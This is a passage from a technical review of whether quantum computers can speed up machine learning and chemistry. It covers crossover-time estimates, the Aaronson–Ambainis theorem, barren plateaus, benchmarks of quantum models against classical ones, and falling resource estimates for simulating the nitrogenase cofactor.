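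Babbush and colleagues then worked through a real method, simulated annealing, which searches for a good solution by making random changes and accepting fewer and fewer of those that make things worse. For a standard test problem with 512 variables, one quantum step needs about 2,600 hard operations and takes 440 milliseconds, while a classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. The quantum computer would overtake a single classical core after 320 days of running, and a million-fold parallel computer after 880,000 years. The 320-day figure assumes a problem that takes 4 × 10^15 classical steps, but they point out that most problems of this size take far fewer. A fourth-power speedup would cut the 880,000 years to five hours, though nobody expects one for simulated annealing.

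Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much work each check could contain if the crossover against a single classical chip had to come within about two weeks. For a quadratic speedup, the limit is 68 yes-or-no logic operations, or a fifth of one low-precision multiplication. A cubic speedup allows 45,800 multiplications and a fourth-power speedup 2.8 million. Running a small neural network with a million weights once takes about a million multiplications, so of these only the fourth-power speedup leaves room for it. They therefore listed several quadratic methods as likely dead ends, including many proposals for machine learning training and Grover's search for drug design. Their limits assume that a chip can do the operations within a check in parallel. If every operation had to wait for the one before, the limit would rise to several thousand multiplications, but they consider that case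 extremely unrealistic.

### What cheaper error correction changes

Since those estimates, the overhead of error correction has fallen a lot, but mostly in qubits rather than time. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimate that a machine with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, where the best earlier estimate was close to a million. They use codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. Each hard operation still takes a full logical cycle of many error checks, so a single processing unit is not much faster than before. Using a tenth of the qubits would let the same hardware budget buy ten quantum computers instead of one, which would make the crossover time ten times shorter, while making each step ten times faster would make it a hundred times shorter.

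*The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) also describes ways to make steps faster by using extra qubits, such as preparing the special states for many hard operations in advance. The remaining limit is the reaction time. A hard operation ends with a measurement, and a classical computer must work out the result before the machine can choose the next operation that depends on it. Estimates usually assume this takes 10 microseconds, but McArdle and colleagues use 1 microsecond for many of theirs.

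Applying these times to Babbush and colleagues' example gives rough estimates. If the 2,600 hard operations run one after another, the crossover for simulated annealing against million-fold parallelism falls from 880,000 years to about 3,000 years at 10 microseconds per operation, or about 30 years at 1 microsecond. With only 100 hard operations per check, the crossover is about a year at 10 microseconds or about three and a half days at 1 microsecond, but Babbush and colleagues thought it unlikely that any interesting check would be so small. All of these figures assume that the special states are ready on time. *Single-shot magic state factories for quantum LDPC codes*, a paper from October 2026, reports that making these states still dominates the overhead in large surface-code machines.

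A step can also take less time than its count of hard operations suggests, because operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. Incudini and Mazzola (2026) used this in an estimate for sampling in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*. They consider a set of spins, each +1 or −1, in which every pair interacts. The task is to draw configurations at random, with low-energy ones more likely by an exact rule. The classical method is a Markov chain, which repeatedly proposes a new configuration and accepts or rejects it according to its energy. If the chain needs 1/δ steps to reach the right distribution, a standard quantum version, called a quantum walk, needs about 1/√δ.

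Even on optimistic hardware that takes 20 nanoseconds per physical operation, the standard quantum walk would have to run for about 1,000 years to overtake a single classical chain running on one programmable chip. More efficient error correction has therefore greatly improved the prospects for quadratic speedups, but not enough to make them useful for AI.

### A larger speedup for sampling

Incudini and Mazzola also developed a new algorithm with a more than quadratic speedup. The quantum computer generates each proposal by simulating how the spins would behave as a quantum system, which finds acceptable configurations far more often. Combined with the quantum walk, this gives roughly a sixth-power speedup. On the same assumed hardware, the crossover falls from 1,000 years to less than a day.

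The speedup is extrapolated from exact calculations for 3 to 10 spins to 50 spins and beyond. The classical comparison is also weak. The modelled chip does about 3 × 10^11 steps in a day, and the number of steps it needs grows about as fast as the number of configurations, so a one-day crossover corresponds to fewer than 40 spins. An AI chip could probably calculate the energy of every configuration of that many spins in less than a minute.

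With a sixth-power speedup, though, a classical computer a million times faster would lengthen the crossover time only about 16-fold, to roughly two weeks. A classical method that scales better with the number of spins would matter more, because it would reduce the power of the speedup. The comparison leaves out parallel tempering, a standard method that runs copies of the system at different temperatures and swaps configurations between them. The benefit to AI would be narrow in any case. Boltzmann machines, an older kind of neural network, learn from samples of this type, but today's leading models don't.

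### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The best-known exponential speedups depend on special structure in the input. Factoring, for example, comes down to finding the period of a sequence that is guaranteed to repeat, and almost no sequences do. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that an exponential speedup on a yes-or-no problem always requires some structure of this kind. In a blog post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson celebrated a proof by two other researchers, but they soon retracted it because of an apparently fatal flaw.

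*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) settled the conjecture with a proof that AI models found. The proof checker Lean has verified the central theorem. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a second argument.

The theorem is about how often an algorithm has to read its input. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers yes or no after T reads from a string of bits. A classical algorithm can then estimate the probability that it answers yes, to within an error ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, using a number of reads at most polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

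The proof uses the fact that the probability of a yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Turturean showed that any such polynomial that varies noticeably from input to input has at least one influential bit, meaning that flipping it changes the probability substantially on average. The classical algorithm repeatedly reads the most influential remaining bit and fixes its value, until the probability is nearly constant. The influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T, and each read reduces that total, so the algorithm stops after a limited number of reads.

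The theorem does not rule out large polynomial speedups, and the estimates above suggest that fourth-power and sixth-power speedups are the ones that could matter. Turturean gives the explicit limit as (4T)^8 / (ε^14 × δ^8) reads. For T = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10^42, far more than the size of any dataset, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at practical sizes.

It also covers only typical inputs, where each bit is like a fair coin toss. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) extends the result to biased coins and to strings with a fixed number of ones. Images and text don't fit these patterns, because neighbouring pixels and words depend on each other. Grover's hard case, one right answer among a million candidates, is also far from typical, because about half the candidates in a random input would be right and a classical search would find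 one quickly.

Problems whose answer is more than a yes or no are another exception. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) cites a search problem, devised by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer reads of the input than a classical computer, even though the input is completely random.

The theorem limits reads, not computing time, so it doesn't affect the case for simulating molecules, where the input is short and the calculation is the hard part. But because of the theorem, anyone proposing an exponential speedup for yes-or-no decisions about large datasets must identify the structure in the data that makes the speedup possible.

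## Machine learning models that run on quantum processors

The proposals in the last two sections would use a quantum computer to speed up methods that classical computers already run. Other researchers use the quantum circuit itself as the model, and small versions run on today's hardware without error correction. Careful tests on ordinary data have mostly found these models no better than classical ones. Teams that include Google researchers have produced two stronger results. A 2025 experiment generated bit strings that are hard for classical models to reproduce, and a 2026 proof showed that a small quantum computer can replace a much larger classical memory. Neither result gives a faster way to train or run models of text, images or molecules.

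### Training a quantum circuit

A parameterized quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, some of which rotate a qubit by an adjustable angle. The angles are adjusted in training, like a neural network's weights. To classify an image, the machine encodes a few of the image's features as rotations. It then alternates the trainable rotations with gates that entangle neighbouring qubits, so that their measurement results depend on each other in ways that unentangled qubits can't reproduce. Finally, it measures one qubit, and the average result over many runs is the model's answer. During training, a classical computer compares the answer with the correct label and adjusts the angles.

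The smallest example has one qubit and one angle θ. The qubit starts at 0, and a rotation by θ changes its amplitudes to (cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)). If a measured 0 counts as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, the average result is cos²(θ/2) − sin²(θ/2), which equals cos θ. Running the circuit at θ + 90° and at θ − 90° and halving the difference between the average results gives −sin θ, the exact slope of cos θ. This method, called the parameter-shift rule, also works for each angle of a larger circuit, but every angle needs its own two settings, each with many runs. A circuit with a million angles would need two million settings for one gradient, while a classical network gets the gradient for all its weights with about three times the computation of running it once.

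### Barren plateaus

Larger circuits have a worse problem, because their slopes can be too small to measure in a practical time. Suppose each of 50 qubits has its own angle and the loss depends on the product of all 50 results. The average of that product is cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θ₅₀. At random angles, its typical size is about 3 × 10^-8, and its slopes are just as small. Detecting a slope that small takes about 10^15 runs, or 36 years at one microsecond each, and every extra qubit doubles the time. If the loss depends on only one qubit, the slope doesn't shrink as qubits are added.

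A circuit has a barren plateau when its loss becomes exponentially flat as the number of qubits grows. Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing*, call this a key obstacle for the whole approach. Deep circuits with random angles have barren plateaus even when the loss depends on only one qubit, because the entangling gates make that qubit depend on the whole register.

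Researchers have found many circuit designs that provably avoid barren plateaus. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023, published in Nature Communications in 2025), Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues asked whether the structure that makes these circuits trainable also makes the quantum computer unnecessary.

The argument starts with the loss, which is an overlap between the input state and the measured quantity traced backwards through the circuit. Describing either one can take 4^n numbers for n qubits, or about 10^30 for 50 qubits. Two unrelated objects in a space this large almost always have an overlap close to zero, which is why plateaus are common. The designs that avoid plateaus keep the traced-back quantity inside a small part of the space, whose size grows only as a power of n, so a classical computer can keep track of that part too.

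For example, in a circuit on 1,000 qubits in a line, with five layers of gates between neighbours, the result of measuring one qubit depends on at most ten qubits, including itself. The first layer connects it to at most one neighbour, and each later layer adds at most two qubits. A classical computer can ignore the rest of the circuit and simulate those ten qubits, which have only 1,024 amplitudes.

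Cerezo and colleagues checked eleven families of trainable circuits and found that each had a small space of this kind and a classical method that runs in polynomial time. If the input is a complicated quantum state, a quantum computer may still have to measure it at the start, but the training can then run on a classical computer. If the input is simple, such as all qubits at 0, a classical computer can do everything.

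This argument rests on a survey of cases, not a proof, and Cerezo and colleagues constructed a counterexample that they describe as highly contrived, a trainable circuit built around a cryptographic problem that classical computers presumably can't solve. For five of the eleven families, the classical method works for most random angles but not necessarily for all, so training might move the circuit to a region where the simulation fails. The argument also doesn't cover circuits that start from well-chosen angles and whose large gradients nobody has proved in general. A polynomial-time simulation can still be too slow in practice, which leaves room for a modest quantum speedup.

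Later work has not closed these gaps. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) gives a general condition for avoiding plateaus and notes that circuits meeting it are not guaranteed to be easy to simulate classically. Yet classical computers can simulate all of the paper's plateau-free examples, and the paper does not claim a quantum advantage. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) still lists the tension between trainability and classical simulability as a central open question.

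### Comparisons with classical models

A quantum model could be useful even if a classical computer can simulate it, as long as it learns from data better than existing models. Many papers have reported this. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) reviewed 55 papers on quantum machine learning whose title or abstract used the word "outperform". About 40% reported that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported that it didn't.

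Bowles and colleagues at the quantum computing company Xanadu then ran their own test. They simulated 12 influential quantum models without noise, on circuits of up to 18 qubits, and compared them with classical models on 160 small datasets. The datasets were of six types, including reduced images of handwritten digits and several kinds of artificial data. The team searched systematically for the best settings of every model, quantum or classical. The classical models were standard ones for small datasets, such as a support vector machine and a small neural network, rather than the state of the art.

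The classical models did better overall. The quantum models didn't catch up as the problems became harder or larger, and almost all did particularly badly on the simplest dataset, two groups of points that a single artificial neuron can separate. Bowles and colleagues also removed the entangling gates from some quantum models, which leaves separate qubits that a laptop can simulate. These versions often did as well or better, so entanglement probably wasn't responsible for what the models had learned.

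They explained the gap between their results and the literature with a thought experiment. Suppose quantum models have an average accuracy of 0.55 and classical models 0.65. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum designs and publish only the best, the published quantum average is 0.74, even if no one cheats. Shrinking the data also causes problems. When researchers reduce images of handwritten digits to 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set.

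Newer benchmarks mostly agree. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*. The quantum models did not surpass the classical ones in overall prediction, stability or training time, but they showed some promise in filtering noise. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) tested two quantum classifiers on six medical datasets, giving the quantum and classical models identical inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one quantum classifier averaged 0.006 below its closest classical counterpart, and the other averaged 0.007 below the best classical model. Neither difference was statistically significant. Configuration errors alone could reverse the conclusion, which may explain part of the disagreement in the literature.

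Two 2026 papers report exceptions. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, a January benchmark on financial data, found a quantum model best at forecasting the volatility of one stock, and slightly behind the best classical models on another stock and a market index. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* reports that quantum models beat classical ones on handwritten digits, by a margin that grows with the size of the data. That contradicts the pattern in Bowles and colleagues' tests, but ordinary convolutional networks already classify about 99.4% of the full-size digits correctly, so beating weaker classical models on this task is weak evidence for quantum models.

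Classical computers can simulate the circuits in all the tests with 18 qubits or fewer, so these tests can show whether quantum models fit the data better than classical ones, but not whether they compute faster. The tests are also weak evidence about models with hundreds of qubits, which nobody can simulate in general. They do show that the many reports of quantum models beating classical ones on small datasets are poor evidence of a future advantage.

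### Google's generative experiment

Cerezo and colleagues' argument concerns averages. A classical computer can often calculate each qubit's average result but not produce complete output strings with the right probabilities. A generative model has to produce complete outputs, so it could be easy to train on a classical computer but hard to run on one. Huang, Broughton and colleagues built such a model and ran it on a 68-qubit Google chip (*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, 2025).

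The model takes a string x of 0s and 1s and returns a random string y, and training has to get the probabilities of the different outputs right. It works in four steps:

1. Every qubit starts at 0. The machine applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit whose input bit is 0 and leaves the others alone.
2. It shifts the phase between each qubit's two amplitudes by an amount that depends on a trainable angle β, one per qubit.
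3. It applies an entangling gate to every pair of neighbours, which flips the sign of an amplitude if both qubits are 1.
4. It applies another Hadamard gate to every qubit and measures them all.

Training is easy because some inputs isolate a qubit. If a qubit's input bit is 0 and its neighbours' bits are all 1, the neighbours stay at 0 and the entangling gates do not affect it. The qubit then outputs 1 with probability sin²β, whatever the rest of the circuit does. If it outputs 1 in a quarter of such cases, β is 30°. A classical computer can therefore find every angle by counting these outputs, without gradients and therefore without a plateau. With the mixture of inputs Google used, about 2% of the training samples isolate a qubit with five neighbours.

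Running the model is hard when the input is mostly 0s, because the entangling gates then link the whole grid. The circuit is shallow, with only a few layers of gates, but measuring it gives the same statistics as running a much deeper circuit on fewer qubits, with one direction of the grid acting as time. Huang and colleagues proved that, under standard conjectures of complexity theory, classical computers can't efficiently sample from such distributions in general. In the experiment, they used this equivalence to run a depth-12 circuit on 68 physical qubits in place of a shallow circuit on 816 qubits.

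The researchers generated training data from the quantum model, with angles chosen in advance, and estimated those angles from 200,000 samples. They gave the same data to decision trees and to transformers, the type of network behind language models, with between 1 million and 100 million parameters. The score was 1 for a perfect match to the target distribution and 0 for random guessing. Both classical models did well at small sizes but fell far behind the quantum chip at larger ones, despite the chip's noise.

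This comparison favours the quantum model, because the data came from a circuit of exactly the same form. The transformers had to learn the rule from the strings alone, while the quantum model only had to learn the circuit's angles. A fairer comparison would be with a classical simulation that is also given the circuit, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulation may still be feasible for a shallow circuit on 816 qubits.

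The researchers relied on Google's earlier random-circuit experiment on 67 qubits to study a model beyond the reach of classical computers. They translated one of its circuits into a shallow circuit with 34,304 qubits, simulated the training, and found that about a million samples would determine the angles more precisely than the chip can apply them. They assessed output quality using scores from the earlier experiment, which a classical simulation would not match even with about 18,000 years on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers. There is good evidence that a quantum computer can sample from this distribution and a classical one can't. But nobody trained and ran the 34,304-qubit model as a single experiment, and the comparison covers only the all-zero input.

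The paper's other main experiment trained a short circuit to do the same thing as a long one, here a simulation of a physical system. Training the whole circuit at once tends to get stuck, because the loss can have exponentially many poor local minima. Huang and colleagues instead trained small overlapping pieces, each of which learned to undo the long circuit's effect on a few qubits. They combined the pieces using a method called sewing, which undoes the effect locally, swaps the restored qubit with a spare, and reapplies the piece. The number of poor local minima for each piece doesn't grow with the size of the circuit, so a few random restarts are enough.

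On 40 qubits, half of them spares, the learned circuits accurately reproduced the system's behaviour at both short and very long times. Huang and colleagues also proved that no classical method can find such short circuits efficiently in general, unless classical computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. However, they designed the physical system to have a short circuit hidden in it, and it is unclear how many systems of scientific interest have one.

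### Why the targets are not text or images

The bit strings in Google's experiment look almost random. *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (Herbst, Brandić and Pérez-Salinas, 2025) explains why this is hard to avoid. The standard proofs that classical computers can't sample from a circuit require the circuit's output probabilities to be spread almost evenly over all possible strings. With 68 qubits there are about 3 × 10^20 strings, so a million samples would almost certainly contain no string twice. Two different models of this kind then look equally far from the data, and a loss that compares their outputs gives no useful signal for training. Herbst and colleagues found that models with a few likely outputs can be trained, but the proofs of classical hardness no longer apply to them.

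Google's model can be trained because some inputs reveal one of its circuit's angles at a time. A collection of sentences or photographs has no such inputs and doesn't come from a quantum circuit of known form. Text is also spread very unevenly over the possible strings of letters, since nearly all of them are nonsense. Huang and colleagues say that practical data suited to such models has yet to be found, and suggest a version that handles ordinary numbers as a next step.

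*Train on classical, deploy on quantum* (2025) takes a related approach with another family of circuits and scales classical training to a thousand qubits. Some circuits in that family are hard to sample from, but Herbst and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the circuits that fit useful data are also hard to sample from.

### Saving memory instead of time

*Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a review of quantum models for network data, says a credible claim of advantage needs a model that is hard to simulate, easy to train, free of hidden data-loading overhead, and tested against strong classical methods. Zhao and colleagues, whose proof about learning from a stream of samples was discussed in the first section, directly address the loading overhead. In one of their tasks, an ordinary classification problem, the machine has to learn a weight for each word from many film reviews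 labelled positive or negative, then predict the label of a new review.

Quantum oracle sketching builds the sign flips that many quantum algorithms use to read data. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, each 0 or 1, and the machine must flip the sign of each amplitude whose entry is 1. It receives random entries one at a time. For each 1 it receives, it turns the phase of the matching amplitude by a small angle, then discards the sample. With a million samples, each turn is 0.18 degrees and each entry appears about 1,000 times, so the turns add up to about 180 degrees, which is a sign flip. Random variation in how often an entry appears causes an error of roughly 6 degrees, which more samples reduce.

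The register needs only enough qubits to label the entries, so it grows very slowly as the number of entries increases. Zhao and colleagues' formula for their classifier gives 55 logical qubits for a table of 50,000 reviews and 100,000 words in which the most common word occurs in 30,000 reviews. Making all three numbers a thousand times larger adds 30 qubits.

The researchers calculated the result that the algorithm is proven to converge to, without running it on a quantum computer or simulating the full circuits. They then compared its memory use with that of classical methods, which produced the savings mentioned in the first section. The million-fold figure is against methods that store the whole dataset, and the ten-thousand-fold figure is against streaming methods, which, like the quantum algorithm, discard each sample after use. However, a streaming classifier needs only about one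 stored number per word. For 100,000 words that is less than half a megabyte, while 60 logical qubits would take more than 300,000 physical qubits at the 2024 error rates discussed in the first section.

Running time is a bigger problem. An algorithm that reads the data Q times needs a fresh batch of samples for each read, and each batch has to be more accurate as Q grows, so the total number of samples is proportional to N × Q² / ε for a table of N entries and an error of ε. With a million entries, 100 reads and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^11 samples. Each sample involves picking out one entry among a million, which takes around 20 hard operations. Run one after another at 10 microseconds each, these operations would take nearly eight months, for a table that a classical computer can hold in a few megabytes. This rough estimate sets the unknown constants to one, and Zhao and colleagues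 point out that many of the operations could run in parallel.

The proof is still remarkable because it holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time. *When AI meets quantum information* describes an earlier result that gave certain quantum networks only a quadratic saving in memory over classical ones. Zhao and colleagues show that if a classical algorithm needs C reads where a quantum one needs Q, a classical machine with the same samples needs memory of at least about C / Q². A speedup must therefore be more than quadratic to save memory, and the saving can then be large. They suggest that even recommendation systems might benefit, because a polynomial gap remains after Tang's algorithm removed the exponential speedup there.

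The proof uses specially constructed datasets, so it shows that no small-memory classical method works on every dataset, but it doesn't show that ordinary reviews are hard for such methods. The comparisons also left out classical methods designed for particular datasets. In theory, a classical computer that can store the data takes about as long as the quantum one, and it may be faster in practice.

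Apart from problems too large for classical memory, the quantum machine could have an advantage only where the data change too fast for a small classical machine to keep up. Zhao and colleagues have in mind particle colliders and telescope surveys, which produce more data than anyone can store. But a problem that requires storing 10^15 numbers, a few petabytes, also needs at least about 10^15 samples. At one microsecond per sample, a single machine would take more than 30 years.

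*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what running the method would take. New samples have to control the computation while it runs, and the quantum state has to survive until the last sample arrives. Current quantum computers mostly run circuits fixed in advance, so Markidis tried a version that first processes the samples classically and compiles them into a circuit. When used to match related DNA sequences, this version needed relatively few samples, but its circuits were too deep for existing devices, and storing them gives up the guaranteed saving in memory. Nobody has yet shown a useful problem on which the quantum method would beat a classical computer with enough memory.

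## The nitrogenase cofactor: a chemistry target solved without a quantum computer

Chemistry avoids most of the data loading and readout problems that machine learning has on a quantum computer. For almost ten years the standard test case has been the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of atoms in an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers cut the estimated size of the quantum computer needed for this problem from four million physical qubits in 2020 to 89,000 in May 2026. But in January 2026 a group led by Garnet Chan, a chemist at Caltech, had already calculated the cofactor's energy on classical computers, using a harder version of the problem than the one used for those estimates.

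### The enzyme and its energy bill

Nitrogen gas makes up about 80% of the air, but plants can't use it because a strong triple bond holds its two atoms together. Nitrogenase, an enzyme in certain soil bacteria, breaks that bond and makes ammonia, which plants can take up. The reaction happens at the enzyme's cofactor, which contains seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulfur and one carbon. The most common proposed mechanism has eight steps, each adding roughly one proton and one electron. It remains unproven because chemists have trouble isolating the intermediate states.

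*Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016) argued that a quantum computer could help work out these steps and that the answer would matter economically. Fertilizer factories make ammonia with the Haber-Bosch process, which needs high temperatures and pressures and uses a significant share of the world's energy, whereas bacteria make it at room temperature. *Qubitization of Arbitrary Basis Quantum Chemistry Leveraging Sparsity and Low Rank Factorization* (Berry, Gidney and colleagues, 2019) went further, describing the biological process as significantly more efficient than the industrial one, and the review *Quantum algorithms for scientific computing* (2023) repeats the claim.

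In *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026), a post on the blog Quantum Frontiers, Chan calls the idea that the enzyme uses much less energy than the Haber-Bosch process "simply false". A catalyst lets a reaction run under milder conditions, but it can't change the energy difference between the starting materials and the products. For each nitrogen molecule, the enzyme uses 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and eight electrons, two of which end up in hydrogen gas instead of ammonia. Chan thinks bacteria arguably use more energy to make ammonia than a modern Haber-Bosch plant does. Engineering a variant of the enzyme that works faster, wastes less on hydrogen or has a smaller carbon footprint is a better hope, but it would require knowing far more than the cofactor's ground-state energy.

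### Why the electrons looked intractable

The speed of a reaction step depends exponentially on an energy difference, so at room temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted speed about fivefold. Chemists therefore aim to keep errors within 1 kilocalorie per mole, a standard called chemical accuracy. This is about 1.6 thousandths of a hartree, their usual unit of energy. The cofactor model that Chan's group solved has a total energy of about −22,140 hartree, so chemical accuracy requires calculating that energy to within one part in 14 million.

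In most simple molecules, electrons sit in pairs in orbitals, the regions they can occupy, and filling the lowest orbitals first gives a good approximation to the ground state. This doesn't hold for the cofactor, where each iron atom has four or five unpaired electrons. Each unpaired electron acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that can point up or down. Its preferred direction depends on neighbouring spins, and some electrons can also spread over several atoms.

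Calculations use a simplified model, called an active space, that includes only the orbitals that matter most. Each orbital can hold one spin-up and one spin-down electron, and a quantum computer uses one qubit for each of these two positions, set to 1 if an electron is there. Reiher and colleagues' model has 54 orbitals and so needs 108 qubits. Chan and colleagues published a second model in 2019 with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which needs 152 qubits. In the worst case, a classical computer would have to store about 3 × 10^32 amplitudes for the first model and 6 × 10^45 for the second. Reiher and colleagues put the limit of exact classical methods at 18 electrons in 18 orbitals.

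### Quantum phase estimation

Quantum phase estimation, the algorithm behind all the estimates below, finds a molecule's energy from how fast an amplitude rotates. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so each has a direction as well as a size, like the hand of a clock. If a molecule is in a state with a definite energy E, its amplitude rotates at a steady rate proportional to E. Interference with a helper qubit reveals the amplitude's direction, which measuring the molecule alone does not.

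The helper starts at 0, and a Hadamard gate puts it into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The machine then lets the simulated molecule evolve for a time t only if the helper is 1, which turns the amplitude of 1 by an angle φ = E × t. After a second Hadamard gate, measuring the helper gives 0 with probability cos²(φ/2): always when φ is 0°, half the time at 90° and never at 180°.

Longer evolution magnifies small differences in energy. If one energy turns the hand 1 degree further than another in a given time, evolving for 180 times as long makes the difference half a turn, which is easy to detect. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes ten times the running time. Repeating a short evolution and averaging the results would take a hundred times the running time for the same gain.

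The algorithm needs a good starting state. This is generally a superposition of states with different energies, and phase estimation returns the energy of one of them at random. If the ground state makes up half of the starting state, about half the runs return its energy, and the user can take the lowest result from several runs. But the ground state's share can shrink exponentially with the size of the problem. If a simple guess is 80% right for each of several independent atoms, the ground state makes up 17% of the whole guess for eight atoms but only about 2 parts in 10 billion for a hundred, and the method would then need billions of runs.

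Newer versions replace the evolution in time with repeated steps of another kind, called a quantum walk, which also turn the amplitude by an angle that depends on the energy. The number of steps is

steps = (π/2) × λ / error

where λ measures the combined size of the terms in the molecule's energy formula. In a 2025 circuit for the 108-qubit model, λ is 21.4 hartree and the error is 0.001 hartree, which gives about 34,000 steps. Each step takes about 10,000 hard operations, for a total of 340 million.

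### Ten years of falling estimates

Reiher and colleagues estimated that finding the energy of the 108-qubit model to within 0.001 hartree would take 111 logical qubits and 10^14 T gates. Their algorithm would simulate the model's evolution in time by applying each term of the energy formula briefly in turn, many times over. The run would take 12 days at their assumed 10 nanoseconds per T gate, or about 30 years at the 10 microseconds per hard operation that later estimates usually assume. They calculated that ten times the accuracy would require 180 million physical qubits if one in 1,000 physical operations failed. Nearly all of those qubits would prepare the special states that T gates use up.

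Most of the later savings came from finding shorter descriptions of the molecule. The repulsion between electrons contributes a number for every combination of four orbitals, about 8.5 million numbers for 54 orbitals, and each step of the quantum walk has to look them up. *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction* (Lee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) compressed them into a few small tables. This reduced the 108-qubit model to 5.3 billion Toffoli gates, almost 10,000 times fewer than the equivalent count for the 2016 method, but required 2,142 logical qubits because the machine needs room for the numbers it looks up. The paper gives a full hardware layout only for this model, which would need four million physical qubits and run in under four days. The 152-qubit model needed 32 billion Toffoli gates.

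Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, reduced the number of steps by having the quantum computer measure a square root. If a quantity is 0.0001 and the answer must be within 0.000002, it is enough to measure its square root, 0.01, to within 0.0001, a tolerance 50 times looser. They rewrote the energy formula as a sum of squares plus a constant just below the ground-state energy, so that the machine can measure the square root of the small remainder. This reduces λ from 58 to 21 hartree for the 108-qubit model and from 180 to 44 hartree for the 152-qubit model. Together with a more compact description of the molecule, it reduced the Toffoli count to 340 million and 1 billion, respectively.

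Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026) focused on machine size in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*. The surface code normally gives each logical qubit its own patch of physical qubits. They packed several logical qubits into shared patches and added further checks across groups of them, which fits up to 4.5 times as many logical qubits into the same area. Dense storage is slow to access, but the algorithm spends most of its time looking up numbers and rarely uses the qubits that represent the electrons, so the slow access adds only about an hour to a run of nearly a month.

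The table lists the main estimates. The 2016, 2020, 2025 and May 2026 figures all assume the same physical error rate. The physical qubit count for the 2025 circuit comes from the 2026 paper.

| Estimate | 108-qubit model: hard operations | 108-qubit model: physical qubits and time | 152-qubit model: hard operations | 152-qubit model: physical qubits and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 × 10^13 | 180 million, 130 days (at ten times the accuracy) | – | – |
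| 2020 | 5.3 × 10^9 | 4 million, under 4 days | 3.2 × 10^10 | – |
| 2025 | 3.4 × 10^8 | 3.2 million, 3 hours | 1.0 × 10^9 | – |
| May 2026 | varies with layout | 89,000, under a month | varies with layout | 167,000, under a month |
| October 2026 | 2.0 × 10^9 | 6,808, 1 day | 6.9 × 10^9 | 7,462, 3.3 days |

Better algorithms account for nearly all the progress up to 2025. They cut the number of hard operations for the 108-qubit model by a factor of about 150,000, but since 2020 they had reduced the running time much more than the size of the machine needed. In *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization*, Caesura, Cortes and colleagues (2025) reported a 427-fold speedup over Lee and colleagues' method for the 152-qubit model, although their circuit has only about seven times fewer Toffoli gates. Most of the speedup must therefore come from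 how they compile the circuit, which avoids using resources on idle logical qubits.

The 36-fold drop in physical qubits between 2025 and May 2026 has several causes. Low and colleagues (2026) roughly calculate that a circuit with only about 130 logical qubits, together with a smaller unit for preparing the special states, would reduce the machine to about 260,000 physical qubits even with ordinary patches. Denser storage and a better layout provide the remaining factor of three. The smaller machine is much slower because, with fewer logical qubits, it must repeat more of the lookups. It uses about 60 million qubit-hours, while a machine with 1.1 million qubits would finish in 1.1 hours and use 1.3 million qubit-hours.

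The paper acknowledges weak points in its estimate. The codes were simulated only up to distance 18, though the calculation needs distances of 20 to 27. The estimate assumes an ideal decoder for the additional checks, and most of the circuit was laid out by hand. It also counts only a single run with a good starting state.

The October figures come from *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) and depend on a different kind of hardware. The team is mostly from the French company Alice & Bob, which builds superconducting "cat" qubits. These qubits can make bit flips, one of the two basic types of error, extremely rare, so the code only has to correct the other type. The design uses about six times as many Toffoli gates as the 2025 circuit for the 108-qubit model, so all of the reduction in qubits comes from the hardware and its codes. But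 the 6,808 figure requires a bit-flip rate of about 1 in 10^16. At 1 in 10^11, the machine would need an estimated 12,000 qubits.

Estimates of the quantum resources needed to break encryption have fallen in a similar way, but nobody has a fast classical method for that problem. For the cofactor, classical methods were improving while the quantum estimates fell.

### The model that a laptop could solve

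The 108-qubit model turned out to be easy to solve. Its ground state lacks the unpaired electrons that make the real cofactor difficult. Chan recalls that standard methods found its energy in a few hours on a laptop, as his group reported in 2019. The 3 × 10^32 amplitudes were a worst case, and this molecule needed far fewer.

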